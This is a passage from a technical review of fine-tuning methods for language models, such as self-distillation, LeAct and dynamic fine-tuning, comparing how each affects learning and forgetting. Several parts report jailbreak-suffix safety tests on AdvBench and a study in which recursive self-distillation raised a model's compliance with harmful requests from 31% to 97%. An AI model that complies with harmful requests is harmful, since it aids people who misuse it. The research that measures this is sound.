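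The experiment does not isolate trace quality, because the two training sets differed in their examples as well as their reasoning. The hinted traces also covered comparisons that the student would have judged wrongly. Mahan and colleagues separately trained the student on GPT-4 traces, filtered by their verdicts, and it scored only 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench. Traces can therefore be poor training data for a student even when the model that wrote them never saw the answer.

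*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much seeing the answer influences the reasoning a model writes. It calculates how far the entropy of the model's prediction at each token drops when the answer is added to the prompt. A large average drop means that the answer helped determine what came next. On the paper's normalized scale, the drop was 47.5 with an ordinary request for reasoning and 52.5 when the prompt told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, so that instruction made the writing depend slightly more on the answer. The drop was only 33.3 when the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without any values, and then followed it.

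Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces for 100,000 user queries, written with the answer visible. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. The score was 35.0% when the trace writer was told to hide the answer. It was 40.0% with outlines, or 44.2% when a model fine-tuned for the purpose wrote them.

The visible answer may not be the main cause of this collapse. The queries contained little competition-level mathematics, and the study gives no AIME score for a student trained on traces written without the answer. On a chat benchmark, though, using 16,000 queries, students scored 44.0% when trained on traces written with the answer visible and 45.2% when trained on ordinary ones.

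### Keeping only traces that help: LeAct

A stricter filter would ask whether a trace makes the right answer more likely. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, apply this test to expert systems that output actions without reasons, such as programs that compute near-optimal poker strategies. The student, Qwen3-8B, first learns the format from examples written by stronger models. Each round then has four steps:

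1. The student sees the state of the game and a verbal summary of the expert's strategy, such as "fold often; call sometimes; raise never". It writes eight traces explaining that strategy.
2. Each trace r receives a score for how much it helps the student predict the expert's action y in state x: log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x). When the expert mixes several actions, the score is an average weighted by the expert's probabilities.
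3. The two highest-scoring traces go into the training set, provided that their scores are above zero.
4. The student trains to write the trace and the expert's exact probabilities from the game state alone. It also trains to write the trace from the hinted prompt, which prepares it for the next round.

The second term of the score is a baseline. LeAct estimates it from four traces that the student writes without a hint. If the student gives the expert's action a probability of 0.3 at baseline and 0.6 after a candidate trace, the score is log 2, or 0.69. A trace that leaves the probability at 0.3 scores zero, and LeAct discards it. In one example, the accepted trace explains that the player's card does not match the card on the table and that the opponent's bet suggests a strong hand. STaR would also accept a trace that merely repeated the recommended action, as long as it ended in the right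 answer.

The score measures a trace's usefulness but not its fit. In LeAct's derivation, the full weight of a trace also includes the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with the hint, which STaR also ignores. Yang and colleagues drop this ratio because it is difficult to compute. They argue that it should rarely change the ranking, but they do not measure it.

The table compares LeAct with direct imitation of the expert's actions and with expert iteration. In expert iteration, the student writes traces without a hint and trains on those whose actions come closest to the expert's. The table reports exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain against the student. Lower is better, and zero is optimal. Leduc is a simplified form of poker.

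| Game | States | Direct imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, small | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc, medium | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, large | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |

Direct imitation was best on the two smaller Leduc games, where the student could largely memorize the expert's strategy. On the largest Leduc game, LeAct was more than five times better than either alternative. In Flop Hold'em, which has about a billion states, LeAct won an average of 0.060 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per hand against direct imitation and 0.062 against expert iteration, with standard errors of 0.013 and 0.028.

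LeAct's lead over expert iteration could have causes other than better selection. LeAct trains on twice as many examples per round, because it uses each trace in two prompts, and its targets are the expert's probabilities instead of the student's own. With the student's own probabilities as targets, LeAct did worse than expert iteration on the medium Leduc game, at 1.06 against 0.44. In a cleaner test on the same game, with one trace kept per state, choosing the trace by score beat choosing it at random.

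LeAct had mixed results in robotics. On a cube-stacking benchmark, the best of 64 attempts at each task placed 88.5% of the cubes on average, up from 82.3% before the LeAct rounds. But the share placed in an average attempt fell from 54.5% to 35.3%, so LeAct helps here only if there is a way to pick out the good attempts.

A trace can also score well by revealing the answer. Peng and colleagues use nearly the same quantity, the share of the answer's improbability that a trace removes, as a warning sign of this. The two uses are compatible because the answers differ in kind. A sound argument should make a poker action predictable, since there are only a few options, but no argument should determine the exact wording of the whole responses that Peng and colleagues use as answers.

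LeAct tries to prevent leaks by giving the student a verbal summary instead of the expert's probabilities, but this does not always work. In the variant that used the student's own probabilities as targets, 93.6% of the hinted traces stated the expert's exact probabilities, which the student had apparently learned in earlier training. However, reciting these numbers does not seem to raise a trace's score. Among traces with positive scores, those that quoted none of the expert's numbers scored higher on average than those that quoted some.

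## The model paraphrases every demonstration: self-distillation fine-tuning

STaR gives the student only the final answer, and only for problems it has failed. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), introduced by Yang and colleagues in 2024, gives the student the whole original response and has it rewrite every demonstration, regardless of difficulty. This tests their broader hypothesis that SFT causes forgetting when its targets are unlike the student's own text. If so, a student trained on its own paraphrases should learn the new task and keep more of its other abilities.

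### From demonstration to paraphrase

The student writes its own version of each reference answer. For mathematics problems, the prompt also encourages step-by-step reasoning, and the original answer replaces any version whose final answer does not match. The student then trains on these targets using ordinary SFT, with only the instruction as input.

The paper's examples suggest that many rewrites change the presentation more than the content. For one GSM8K problem, the student turned three lines of arithmetic into a paragraph with the same calculations. For a function-calling task, it copied the correct call unchanged and added an explanation. Copying the call doesn't make the student more likely to produce it without the reference, so any benefit in that case has to come from the added explanation, which resembles a chat model's normal answers.

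Open-ended responses have no final answer to compare, and Yang and colleagues describe their quality checks only as simple heuristics. In one of their examples, the student wrote that the Python expression a[1:3:2] returns the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5, but it returns only the element at position 1.

### Results with Llama-2

Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model now mainly of historical interest. The training sets below cover function calling (OpenFunctions), mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (MagiCoder). HumanEval is a programming test. All scores are percentages.

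| Training data | Targets | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| OpenFunctions | Original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| OpenFunctions | Rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | Original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K | Rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| MagiCoder | Original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| MagiCoder | Rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

The clearest result is on GSM8K, where training on the original OpenFunctions responses lowered the student's math score by 7.9 points and training on the rewrites lowered it by 0.3. The difference is about 100 test problems.

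The differences on the new tasks are much less certain. The OpenFunctions scores are all multiples of 1/112, which suggests a test of 112 questions, so the rewrites' lead of 1.8 points would be two questions. Rewriting lowered the target-task score only on MagiCoder, by one HumanEval problem out of 164. It also did least to prevent forgetting on that dataset, where function calling fell from 19.6% to 8.0% even with rewritten targets.

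Neither kind of training affected the student's general knowledge much. Training on the original targets mainly reduced its ability to apply skills and follow instructions, and also undid some of its safety training.

### Safety and helpfulness

To measure safety, Yang and colleagues gave each model harmful requests from AdvBench, with and without a jailbreak, which here is a suffix designed to stop the model from refusing. To measure helpfulness, they had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the share of safe responses with the jailbreak and the win rate for helpfulness.

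| Training data | Safe under jailbreak, original | Safe under jailbreak, rewritten | Win rate, original | Win rate, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions | 87.3% | 94.4% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| GSM8K | 54.8% | 65.6% | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| MagiCoder | 83.7% | 88.7% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Alpaca | 52.7% | 86.2% | 27.6% | 65.1% |
| Dolly | 26.5% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 57.5% |
| LIMA | 58.1% | 78.1% | 41.3% | 59.4% |
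| OpenHermes | 61.5% | 87.5% | 65.3% | 72.9% |

The last four datasets contain general instructions. Before training, the student was safe under jailbreak 88.9% of the time and had a win rate of 66.0%. Rewriting improved safety on all seven datasets, but after GSM8K training the student was still 23 points less safe than before training.

Part of the gain in helpfulness may come from the judge's preference for long answers. For example, the student expanded a one-sentence Alpaca answer about types of machine learning into a numbered list with a short paragraph on each. The safety score is also crude because it matches keywords. A reply that neither refuses nor helps can count as unsafe, and one that refuses politely before complying can count as safe.

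Training on self-generated targets does not always protect safety. In an experiment that used no demonstrations, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*) started from safe answers to 20 harmful requests and repeatedly trained Qwen3-14B to match its own behaviour with the word "Excellent" added to the prompt. The model's compliance with other harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 97%.

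### Mixing original and rewritten targets

To test the hypothesis more directly, Yang and colleagues varied the share of rewritten targets from none to all. To see how far training moved the student, they measured the distance between its weights before and after training, and the similarity in wording and meaning between its AdvBench responses before and after.

As the share of rewrites rose, the model's weights and responses changed less, and its scores on mathematics, safety and helpfulness improved. In a companion experiment, training on more examples caused larger shifts and more forgetting.

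The steady trend makes it unlikely that the main results came from one lucky run, and it fits the hypothesis well. But it does not show that closeness to the student's own text is the cause, because raising the share of rewrites also makes the targets longer, more conversational and more explanatory. A stronger test would add another model's paraphrases that matched the student's in length and quality but were less probable for the student.

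The similarity measure also overlaps with one of the outcomes, because the untrained student refuses almost every AdvBench request and a student that starts to comply will necessarily write something different. Measuring the change in the weights avoids this problem but cannot show which abilities were lost.

### How far the results extend

Yang and colleagues trained on only 2,000 examples from most of the larger datasets and 20,000 from OpenHermes. They mostly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Forgetting was worse when they trained all of Llama-2's weights on GSM8K. With the original targets, function calling fell from 19.6% to 5.4% and safety under jailbreak fell to 37.3%. With the rewrites, they fell to 16.1% and 63.5%.

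Rewriting helped the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct less on GSM8K. After training on OpenFunctions, the model scored 79.5% with rewrites and 77.8% with the originals, compared with 81.6% before training. Safety under jailbreak still differed widely, at 96.2% with rewrites and 79.8% with the originals.

The experiments also don't show whether hard demonstrations need rewriting more than easy ones, because the student rewrote both. The fallback makes this harder to judge, since it tends to keep the hardest originals unchanged. A fixed prompt also doesn't control how close each rewrite comes to the student's unprompted style. Wang and colleagues later addressed this by training the rewriter.

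### A second method called SDFT

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same name and abbreviation for a different method. Both methods show a copy of the student the demonstration. In the 2024 method, which can be called offline SDFT, the copy writes a new target before training starts. In the 2026 method, on-policy SDFT, the copy acts as a teacher that guides the student's own attempts during training:

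1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question, the demonstration as an example of a response, and a request to answer in its own way. It does not write anything. Instead, it computes its probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's answer.
3. The student's weights change to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, so they follow a running average of them.

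The last step is a compromise between a teacher with frozen weights and a teacher identical to the current student. The frozen teacher gave worse results because it did not benefit from what the student had learned, and the identical one made training unstable.

The loss measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a question x, a demonstration d and a student answer y, it is

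L = Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v | x, d, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log [p_T(v | x, d, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / p_S(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for vocabulary item v. This is the "forward" form of the divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with the reverse form, which swaps the two distributions, but found that the forward form worked best in practice.

The gradient on the logit of token v is p_S(v) − p_T(v), so the teacher's probabilities replace the one-hot vector of ordinary SFT. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the teacher, which can see the demonstration, gives it 0.6, training pushes the token's logit up by 0.59 instead of 0.99. If both give the token 0.6, there is no push. SFT on a rewrite containing that token would still push its logit up by 0.40, and such pushes cancel out only on average, over many sampled rewrites.

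On-policy SDFT has no verifier and no fallback, so it depends entirely on the teacher's ability to use the demonstration. To check this ability, Shenfeld and colleagues tested the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on function-calling problems. It solved all of them with the demonstration in its prompt and 42% without it. They also read 50 of its traces and judged the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the untrained student was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a student trained by SFT on the demonstrations.

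### Learning and forgetting with on-policy SDFT

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, function calling and medical questions. Each table cell gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average over six older benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction following.

| Training | Chemistry / older | Function calling / older | Medicine / older |
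|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| On-policy SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

On-policy SDFT learned more than SFT on all three tasks and lost at most one point on the older benchmarks. Dynamic fine-tuning, which down-weights improbable tokens, also reduced forgetting but learned much less on chemistry. The largest single loss under SFT was in instruction following, which fell from 74.3% to 35.3% after chemistry training, compared with a fall to 66.8% under on-policy SDFT.

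The method can also use demonstrations that lack a reasoning trace. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical responses without reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. On-policy SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens, because the student was not trained to imitate the short responses.

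This may not hold for every reasoning model. The documentation for *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, Thinking Machines' implementation of the 2026 method, warns that it will probably work poorly with the long-thinking models Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 unless the developer regenerates the demonstrations for them. Other studies have found that self-distillation can harm long reasoning.

### Sampling before training or during it

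A teacher good enough to guide the student could also write the targets in advance, as in offline SDFT. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on function calling, using the same teacher as on-policy SDFT. One student was trained by SFT on the teacher's answers, much as in offline SDFT but without an answer check. Another was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on those fixed answers. Neither was as accurate as on-policy SDFT, so results depend on when the training text is generated and whether the teacher or the student generates it, as well as on the teacher's quality.

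*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a similar comparison in programming. The teacher model receives test results and any correct solutions the student has found, but no expert demonstrations. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 42.7% after SFT on the teacher's successful answers, and 48.8% after on-policy training with the teacher's probabilities. Its average score on other benchmarks fell from 43.5% to 41.4% with SFT and to 42.4% with on-policy training. SFT on text written in advance therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from on-policy training and lost one more point on the other benchmarks.

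On-policy SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. Any method that generates text needs some of this extra computation and time. Offline SDFT also has to write a response to every demonstration, but it does so only once and can reuse the responses in many training runs, whereas on-policy SDFT generates new answers on every pass through the data in every run.

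The on-policy student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text...", which make sense only for a teacher with a text in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues suppress these by excluding the first few tokens of each response from the loss.

### When the student knows too little

A small model may be unable to use the demonstration well enough to teach itself. On chemistry, on-policy SDFT scored 3.3 points below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter student, 4.0 above it with 7 billion and 6.9 above it with 14 billion.

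Missing facts cause a different problem. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about natural disasters that occurred after its training data ended. On-policy SDFT reached 89% accuracy and SFT 80%, but the SDFT teacher saw both the answer and the relevant Wikipedia article, while SFT used only the questions and answers. SDFT's accuracy was 75% when the teacher saw only the article. It was lower still when the teacher saw only the answer, so SFT did better when both methods had the same information.

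Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose a method that keeps the teacher but drops the student's attempts. In gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), the teacher sees the demonstration and a request to repeat it. Both models then predict each token of the original response, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. GCD therefore rewrites no text and generates none during training. It only softens the targets. The four methods combine two choices:

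| Method | Text used in training | What the student learns to match |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Original response | Each token of the text |
| Offline SDFT | Rewrite produced before training | Each token of the text |
| On-policy SDFT | Student's current attempt | Teacher's probabilities |
| GCD | Original response | Teacher's probabilities |

Zhu and colleagues compared three of these on 400 questions about news from after the models' original training. They used reworded versions of the questions and answers as training data. "Older" is the average score on five general benchmarks.

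| Student | Before: news / older | SFT | On-policy SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5 / 64.4 | 36.8 / 57.4 | 10.3 / 59.7 | 38.0 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0 / 62.0 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 38.8 / 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3 / 66.0 | 48.3 / 60.5 | 5.8 / 65.1 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

On-policy SDFT preserved the most performance on the older benchmarks, but it learned very little of the news. Zhu and colleagues argue that a student without the relevant facts writes mostly wrong answers, so the teacher has to guide text that is already wrong. Changing the learning rate helped only marginally.

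The choice between forward and reverse divergence matters greatly for new facts. Suppose the student gives the right name a probability of 0.01 and a wrong name 0.99, while the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The forward divergence pushes the right name's logit up by 0.59, but the reverse divergence pushes it up by only 0.05, because it weights each token by the student's own probability. Switching GCD to the reverse form cut the 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy on the news questions from 38.0% to 11.0%. Zhu and colleagues ran on-policy SDFT with the forward form, so the reverse form's weakness does not explain SDFT's poor result in their comparison.

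On four tasks that the students could already partly do (function calling and three sets of science questions), GCD beat SFT by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the student. On-policy SDFT fell below SFT for all four students, which conflicts with Shenfeld and colleagues' results. With Llama-3.1-8B, it even lowered the average from 48.0% to 41.4%. The comparison did not include Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the 2026 SDFT paper, and it used each student as it was after four passes through the data, not the version that did best on held-out questions. On-policy SDFT may be more sensitive to the student and the training schedule than its original results suggest.

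GCD did little to reduce forgetting. After training on function calling, every student averaged less than one point higher on the older benchmarks with GCD than with SFT. At positions where the teacher gave the demonstration's next token a probability below 85%, the 3-billion-parameter student put 0.88 of its probability on its five most likely tokens before training. Those same five tokens received 0.05 after SFT and 0.10 after GCD. GCD therefore still removed most of the probability the student had originally given them, which helps to explain the forgetting.

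### Learning several tasks in a row

Forgetting matters most when a developer trains one model on a series of tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student on their three tasks in sequence. With on-policy SDFT, the student learned each task while retaining the others, whereas with SFT, its performance on each task dropped once training on the next began.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theoretical explanation. They model reasoning as a path through a network of steps, most of them routine and a few essential. The teacher's hint contains only the essential steps, so self-distillation changes the student's behaviour only at those points. SFT trains on the whole path and overwrites the routine steps that earlier tasks also use. But they assume that tasks conflict only in their routine steps, which self-distillation leaves alone, so much of self-distillation's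 advantage follows from that assumption.

Results were very different on a longer sequence of training stages. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the feedback-based method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* to train a student on mathematics, science, function calling and programming, in that order. With a frozen teacher, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell to 34.4% by the end. Function calling ended at 9.9%, below the 48.9% the student scored before any training. Another version, whose teacher followed the student more quickly, collapsed after the third stage. A student trained with GRPO finished above its starting level in every category.

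Both methods in that experiment trained on the student's own attempts, so training on on-policy text cannot be enough to prevent forgetting. Matching a teacher at every token moved the student's weights further than GRPO did, and it reinforced the teacher's errors and formatting habits along with its useful guidance. The teacher might be more reliable when it is given expert demonstrations instead of feedback, but the three-task sequence is too short to show whether on-policy SDFT would avoid the same decline.

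## Rewriting only the problems the model fails

Offline SDFT rewrites every demonstration, including those for problems the student can already solve. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao and colleagues let the student attempt each problem first and show it the expert's solution only if it fails. They also report the separate effect of rewriting demonstrations for the failed problems, so the paper is one of the most direct tests of whether hard demonstrations are worth rewriting.

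### Attempt, rewrite, fall back

The demonstrations came from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Zhao and colleagues sampled 50,000 and kept about 48,000 after removing overlong ones. They trained two students: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics but has had no explicit instruction tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model. Each problem goes through up to three stages:

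1. The student writes ten solutions from the problem alone. If any are correct, one of them, picked at random, becomes the target.
2. If all ten are wrong, the student writes ten more with the expert's solution in its prompt. The prompt tells it to use that solution only as guidance and to explain the reasoning in its own words. Again, a random correct solution becomes the target.
3. If these are all wrong too, the expert's solution becomes the target.

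| Student | Solved alone | Rewritten | Fallback | Share of failed problems recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28,752 | 11,620 | 7,634 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26,947 | 16,335 | 4,719 | 78% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen recovered fewer problems because it follows instructions less well. For Qwen, the procedure takes about 673,000 sampled solutions to produce 40,372 new targets.

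The student could probably have solved some of the recovered problems without the expert's solution. A student with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten more unaided attempts. Those extra attempts would have been a useful control.

### The importance-weight argument

Zhao and colleagues justify rewriting with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. The goal is a high average reward r (1 for a correct solution, 0 otherwise) on solutions drawn from the student's distribution p. The demonstrations come from a different distribution, q, so each has to carry a weight:

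E_{y∼p}[r(x, y)] = E_{y∼q}[ (p(y | x) / q(y | x)) · r(x, y) ]

The estimate becomes unreliable when p and q are far apart. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions. The student writes the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, while experts write the first 1% of the time and the second 99%. The weights are then 90 and 0.1. A set of 100 expert solutions contains one example of the first solution on average, and that example has about 90% of the total weight, but 37% of such sets contain no example of it. If rewriting brings the demonstrations to an even split, the weights fall to 1.8 and 0.2, and the estimate no longer depends on one example.

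Ordinary SFT applies no such weights, so the argument needs a further step to explain why SFT goes wrong. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, supply one by rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over the student's own samples. For a demonstration y*, it is

∇L = E_{y∼p}[ (1[y = y*] / p(y | x)) · (−∇ log p(y | x)) ]

In this form, SFT looks like reinforcement learning with a reward for reproducing the demonstration exactly, multiplied by 1/p. Wu and colleagues argue that the 1/p factor makes the gradient too large for improbable demonstrations, which destabilizes training and harms generalization.

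The identity is correct, but that conclusion does not follow from it. If the student writes y* in one of every 100 samples, the factor is 100, so the factor and the rarity of y* cancel on average. An algorithm that sampled from the student would get a very noisy gradient. SFT avoids this noise because it always takes y* from the dataset. Wang and colleagues, whose warning about this factor appeared in the first section, therefore use it only to interpret the mismatch.

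A second version of the claim is based on gradients instead of sampling. In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the gradient as growing without limit in proportion to 1/p. That is true of the derivative of −log p with respect to p, but the derivative with respect to the token's logit never exceeds 1 in size.

### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues' remedy is dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability to cancel the supposed 1/p:

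L_DFT = −Σₜ sg[pₜ] log pₜ

Here pₜ is the student's probability for the target token at position t, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the factor as a constant. Weighting by the probability of the whole response follows the derivation most closely, but it left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.8% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 15.9% before training. Weighting token by token raised the score to 31.6%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary SFT.

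*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler account of DFT, showing that it essentially maximizes the sum of the target tokens' probabilities, while SFT maximizes the sum of their logarithms. For a target token with probability p, the upward push on its logit is p(1 − p) under DFT and 1 − p under SFT. DFT therefore pushes hardest on tokens at p = 0.5 and barely moves those near 0 or 1.

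This also explains why rewriting and DFT might work well together. The expert's skipped step from the first section is a single token at p = 0.01, which DFT pushes up by only 0.01. When rewriting expands that step into four tokens, each at p = 0.6, DFT gives them a total push of 0.96.

Li and colleagues tested the account by using the ordinary SFT loss but leaving out tokens with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 38.2%, compared with 36.5% for their version of DFT and 22.7% for SFT on all tokens. Most of DFT's benefit in mathematics therefore seems to come from ignoring improbable tokens, and explaining it doesn't require importance weights.

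The benefit depends on how much the student already knows. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens in these mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81. On puzzles made of ASCII-art lettering, where the average was about 0.01, SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 0% to 35.2%, but the DFT-like loss left it at 0%. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with factual questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They warn that DFT may work poorly on hard examples because it gives them little weight.

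In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) point out that DFT can also concentrate training on a shrinking part of the data, because it favors demonstrations that are already likely under the student model and makes them more likely. To limit the model's drift, they add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Llama-2-7B averaged 31.4% before training on 10,000 medical questions, 29.2% after training with DFT alone, and 42.0% after training with the penalty added. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the anchored method on a model with 744 billion parameters.

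Zhao and colleagues describe the second half of their method as importance sampling on the rewritten data. The weight for each token should be the student's probability divided by the probability under the distribution that produced the target. Following earlier work, they set the denominator to 1, which turns the loss into DFT. This approximation is least accurate when the first stage succeeds and the student writes the target itself. The true ratio is then 1 at the start of training, but a token to which the student assigns a probability of 0.6 receives a weight of 0.6.

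### Main results

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks: Math500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Each score is an average over 16 sampled sets of answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.67 | 15.41 |
| SFT, original targets | 23.23 | 11.39 |
| SFT, three-stage targets | 30.33 | 19.14 |
| DFT, original targets | 36.61 | 22.54 |
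| DFT, three-stage targets | 42.03 | 24.05 |

The new targets helped in all four comparisons. The clearest case is Llama under SFT, where training on the expert solutions lowered accuracy by 4 points and training on the new targets raised it by almost 4. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that instruction-tuned models benefit less from rewriting holds only under DFT, where Llama gained 1.5 points and Qwen 5.4. Under SFT, Llama gained slightly more than Qwen (7.8 points against 7.1).

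For both students, DFT on the original solutions beat SFT on the new targets, so changing the loss did more than changing the data. However, the choice of learning rate may have affected this comparison. Zhao and colleagues used one learning rate per student, which Zhang and colleagues argue is unfair to one method or the other, because multiplying the loss by a factor is much like changing the learning rate. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method and trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, SFT scored 23.9% on competition problems and DFT 17.1%. Their data also differed from Zhao and colleagues', so the learning rate may not fully explain the different result. Comparisons between original and new targets under the same loss are less vulnerable to this problem.

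Zhao and colleagues also present the training curves as evidence of stability, since the DFT loss falls close to zero within 40 to 50 steps. But the DFT loss for a token is −p log p, where p is the probability the student gives that token, and this is small when p is near 0 as well as when it is near 1. A token at p = 0.01 adds 4.61 to the SFT loss but only 0.05 to the DFT loss. Wu and colleagues found that DFT leaves more of the training tokens at both extremes, so the loss can be low even though the student has not learned some tokens. Many of the tokens with p near 0 were connecting words and punctuation, which may matter little.

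Part of Qwen's improvement over the untrained model may come from learning the chat format. Zhao and colleagues follow the evaluation of Wu and colleagues, which puts each question inside a chat template, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B has had no instruction tuning to prepare it for one. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the untrained model averages 26.5% with a template and 38.2% without one on a nearly identical set of benchmarks. A student could gain many points just by learning to answer normally inside the template, and its own correct solutions are good training data for that. Llama's results are less likely to be affected, since its instruction tuning already covers the chat format.

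All five benchmarks test only mathematics, so the study does not measure forgetting. Wang and colleagues later measured it, using the three-stage scheme as a baseline for their own method.

### How much the hard problems contribute

Zhao and colleagues tested each kind of new target separately. They trained Qwen with DFT, using one kind of new target at a time and keeping the expert's solutions for the other problems. In the table, "larger tests" is the average of Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

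| Targets replaced | All five | Larger tests | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.61 | 44.31 | 6.68 | 43.44 |
| Failed problems (rewrites) | 38.36 | 44.93 | 8.54 | 48.44 |
| Solved problems (own solutions) | 38.83 | 44.33 | 10.19 | 50.94 |
| Both | 42.03 | 47.12 | 14.58 | 54.22 |

Rewriting the targets for the failed problems added 1.8 points, and replacing those for the solved problems added 2.2. There were 11,620 rewrites and 28,752 replacements, so each rewrite added about twice as much on average. Rewriting added even more, 3.2 points, when the solved problems already had new targets. Perhaps a mixture of the expert's style and the student's own is harder to learn than either alone, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

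These differences depend on very few problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. About four fifths of the gain from rewriting failed problems came from these two tests, as did nearly all of the gain from replacing solved ones. On the three larger tests, rewriting failed problems gained 0.6 points and replacing solved ones gained 0.02. Only the combination clearly improved scores on the larger tests, by 2.8 points.

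Averaging scores over 16 evaluation runs reduces noise, but not enough to show whether the smaller differences are real. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between single runs, which averaging 16 runs would reduce to between 1.3 and 3.8. The 1.9-point gain on AIME from rewriting failed problems is within that range. Averaging also does not reduce variation between training runs, and Zhao and colleagues do not report repeating theirs.

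The baselines, at least, replicate well. For DFT or its equivalent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wu and colleagues report an average of 37.2%, Zhao and colleagues 36.6% and Li and colleagues 36.5%. Replacing both kinds of target gains 5.4 points, far more than this 0.7-point spread. Rewriting only the failed problems gains 1.8 points, which is also more than the spread, but Li and colleagues got almost the same score (38.2%) without rewriting, by leaving out the improbable tokens.

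### Did the rewrites become easier to learn?

If rewriting works by bringing targets closer to the student's own distribution, the student should give the rewrites a higher probability than the originals. Zhao and colleagues report average log-probabilities for each group of problems; values closer to zero mean the text is more probable.

| Student | Problems | Original | New target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
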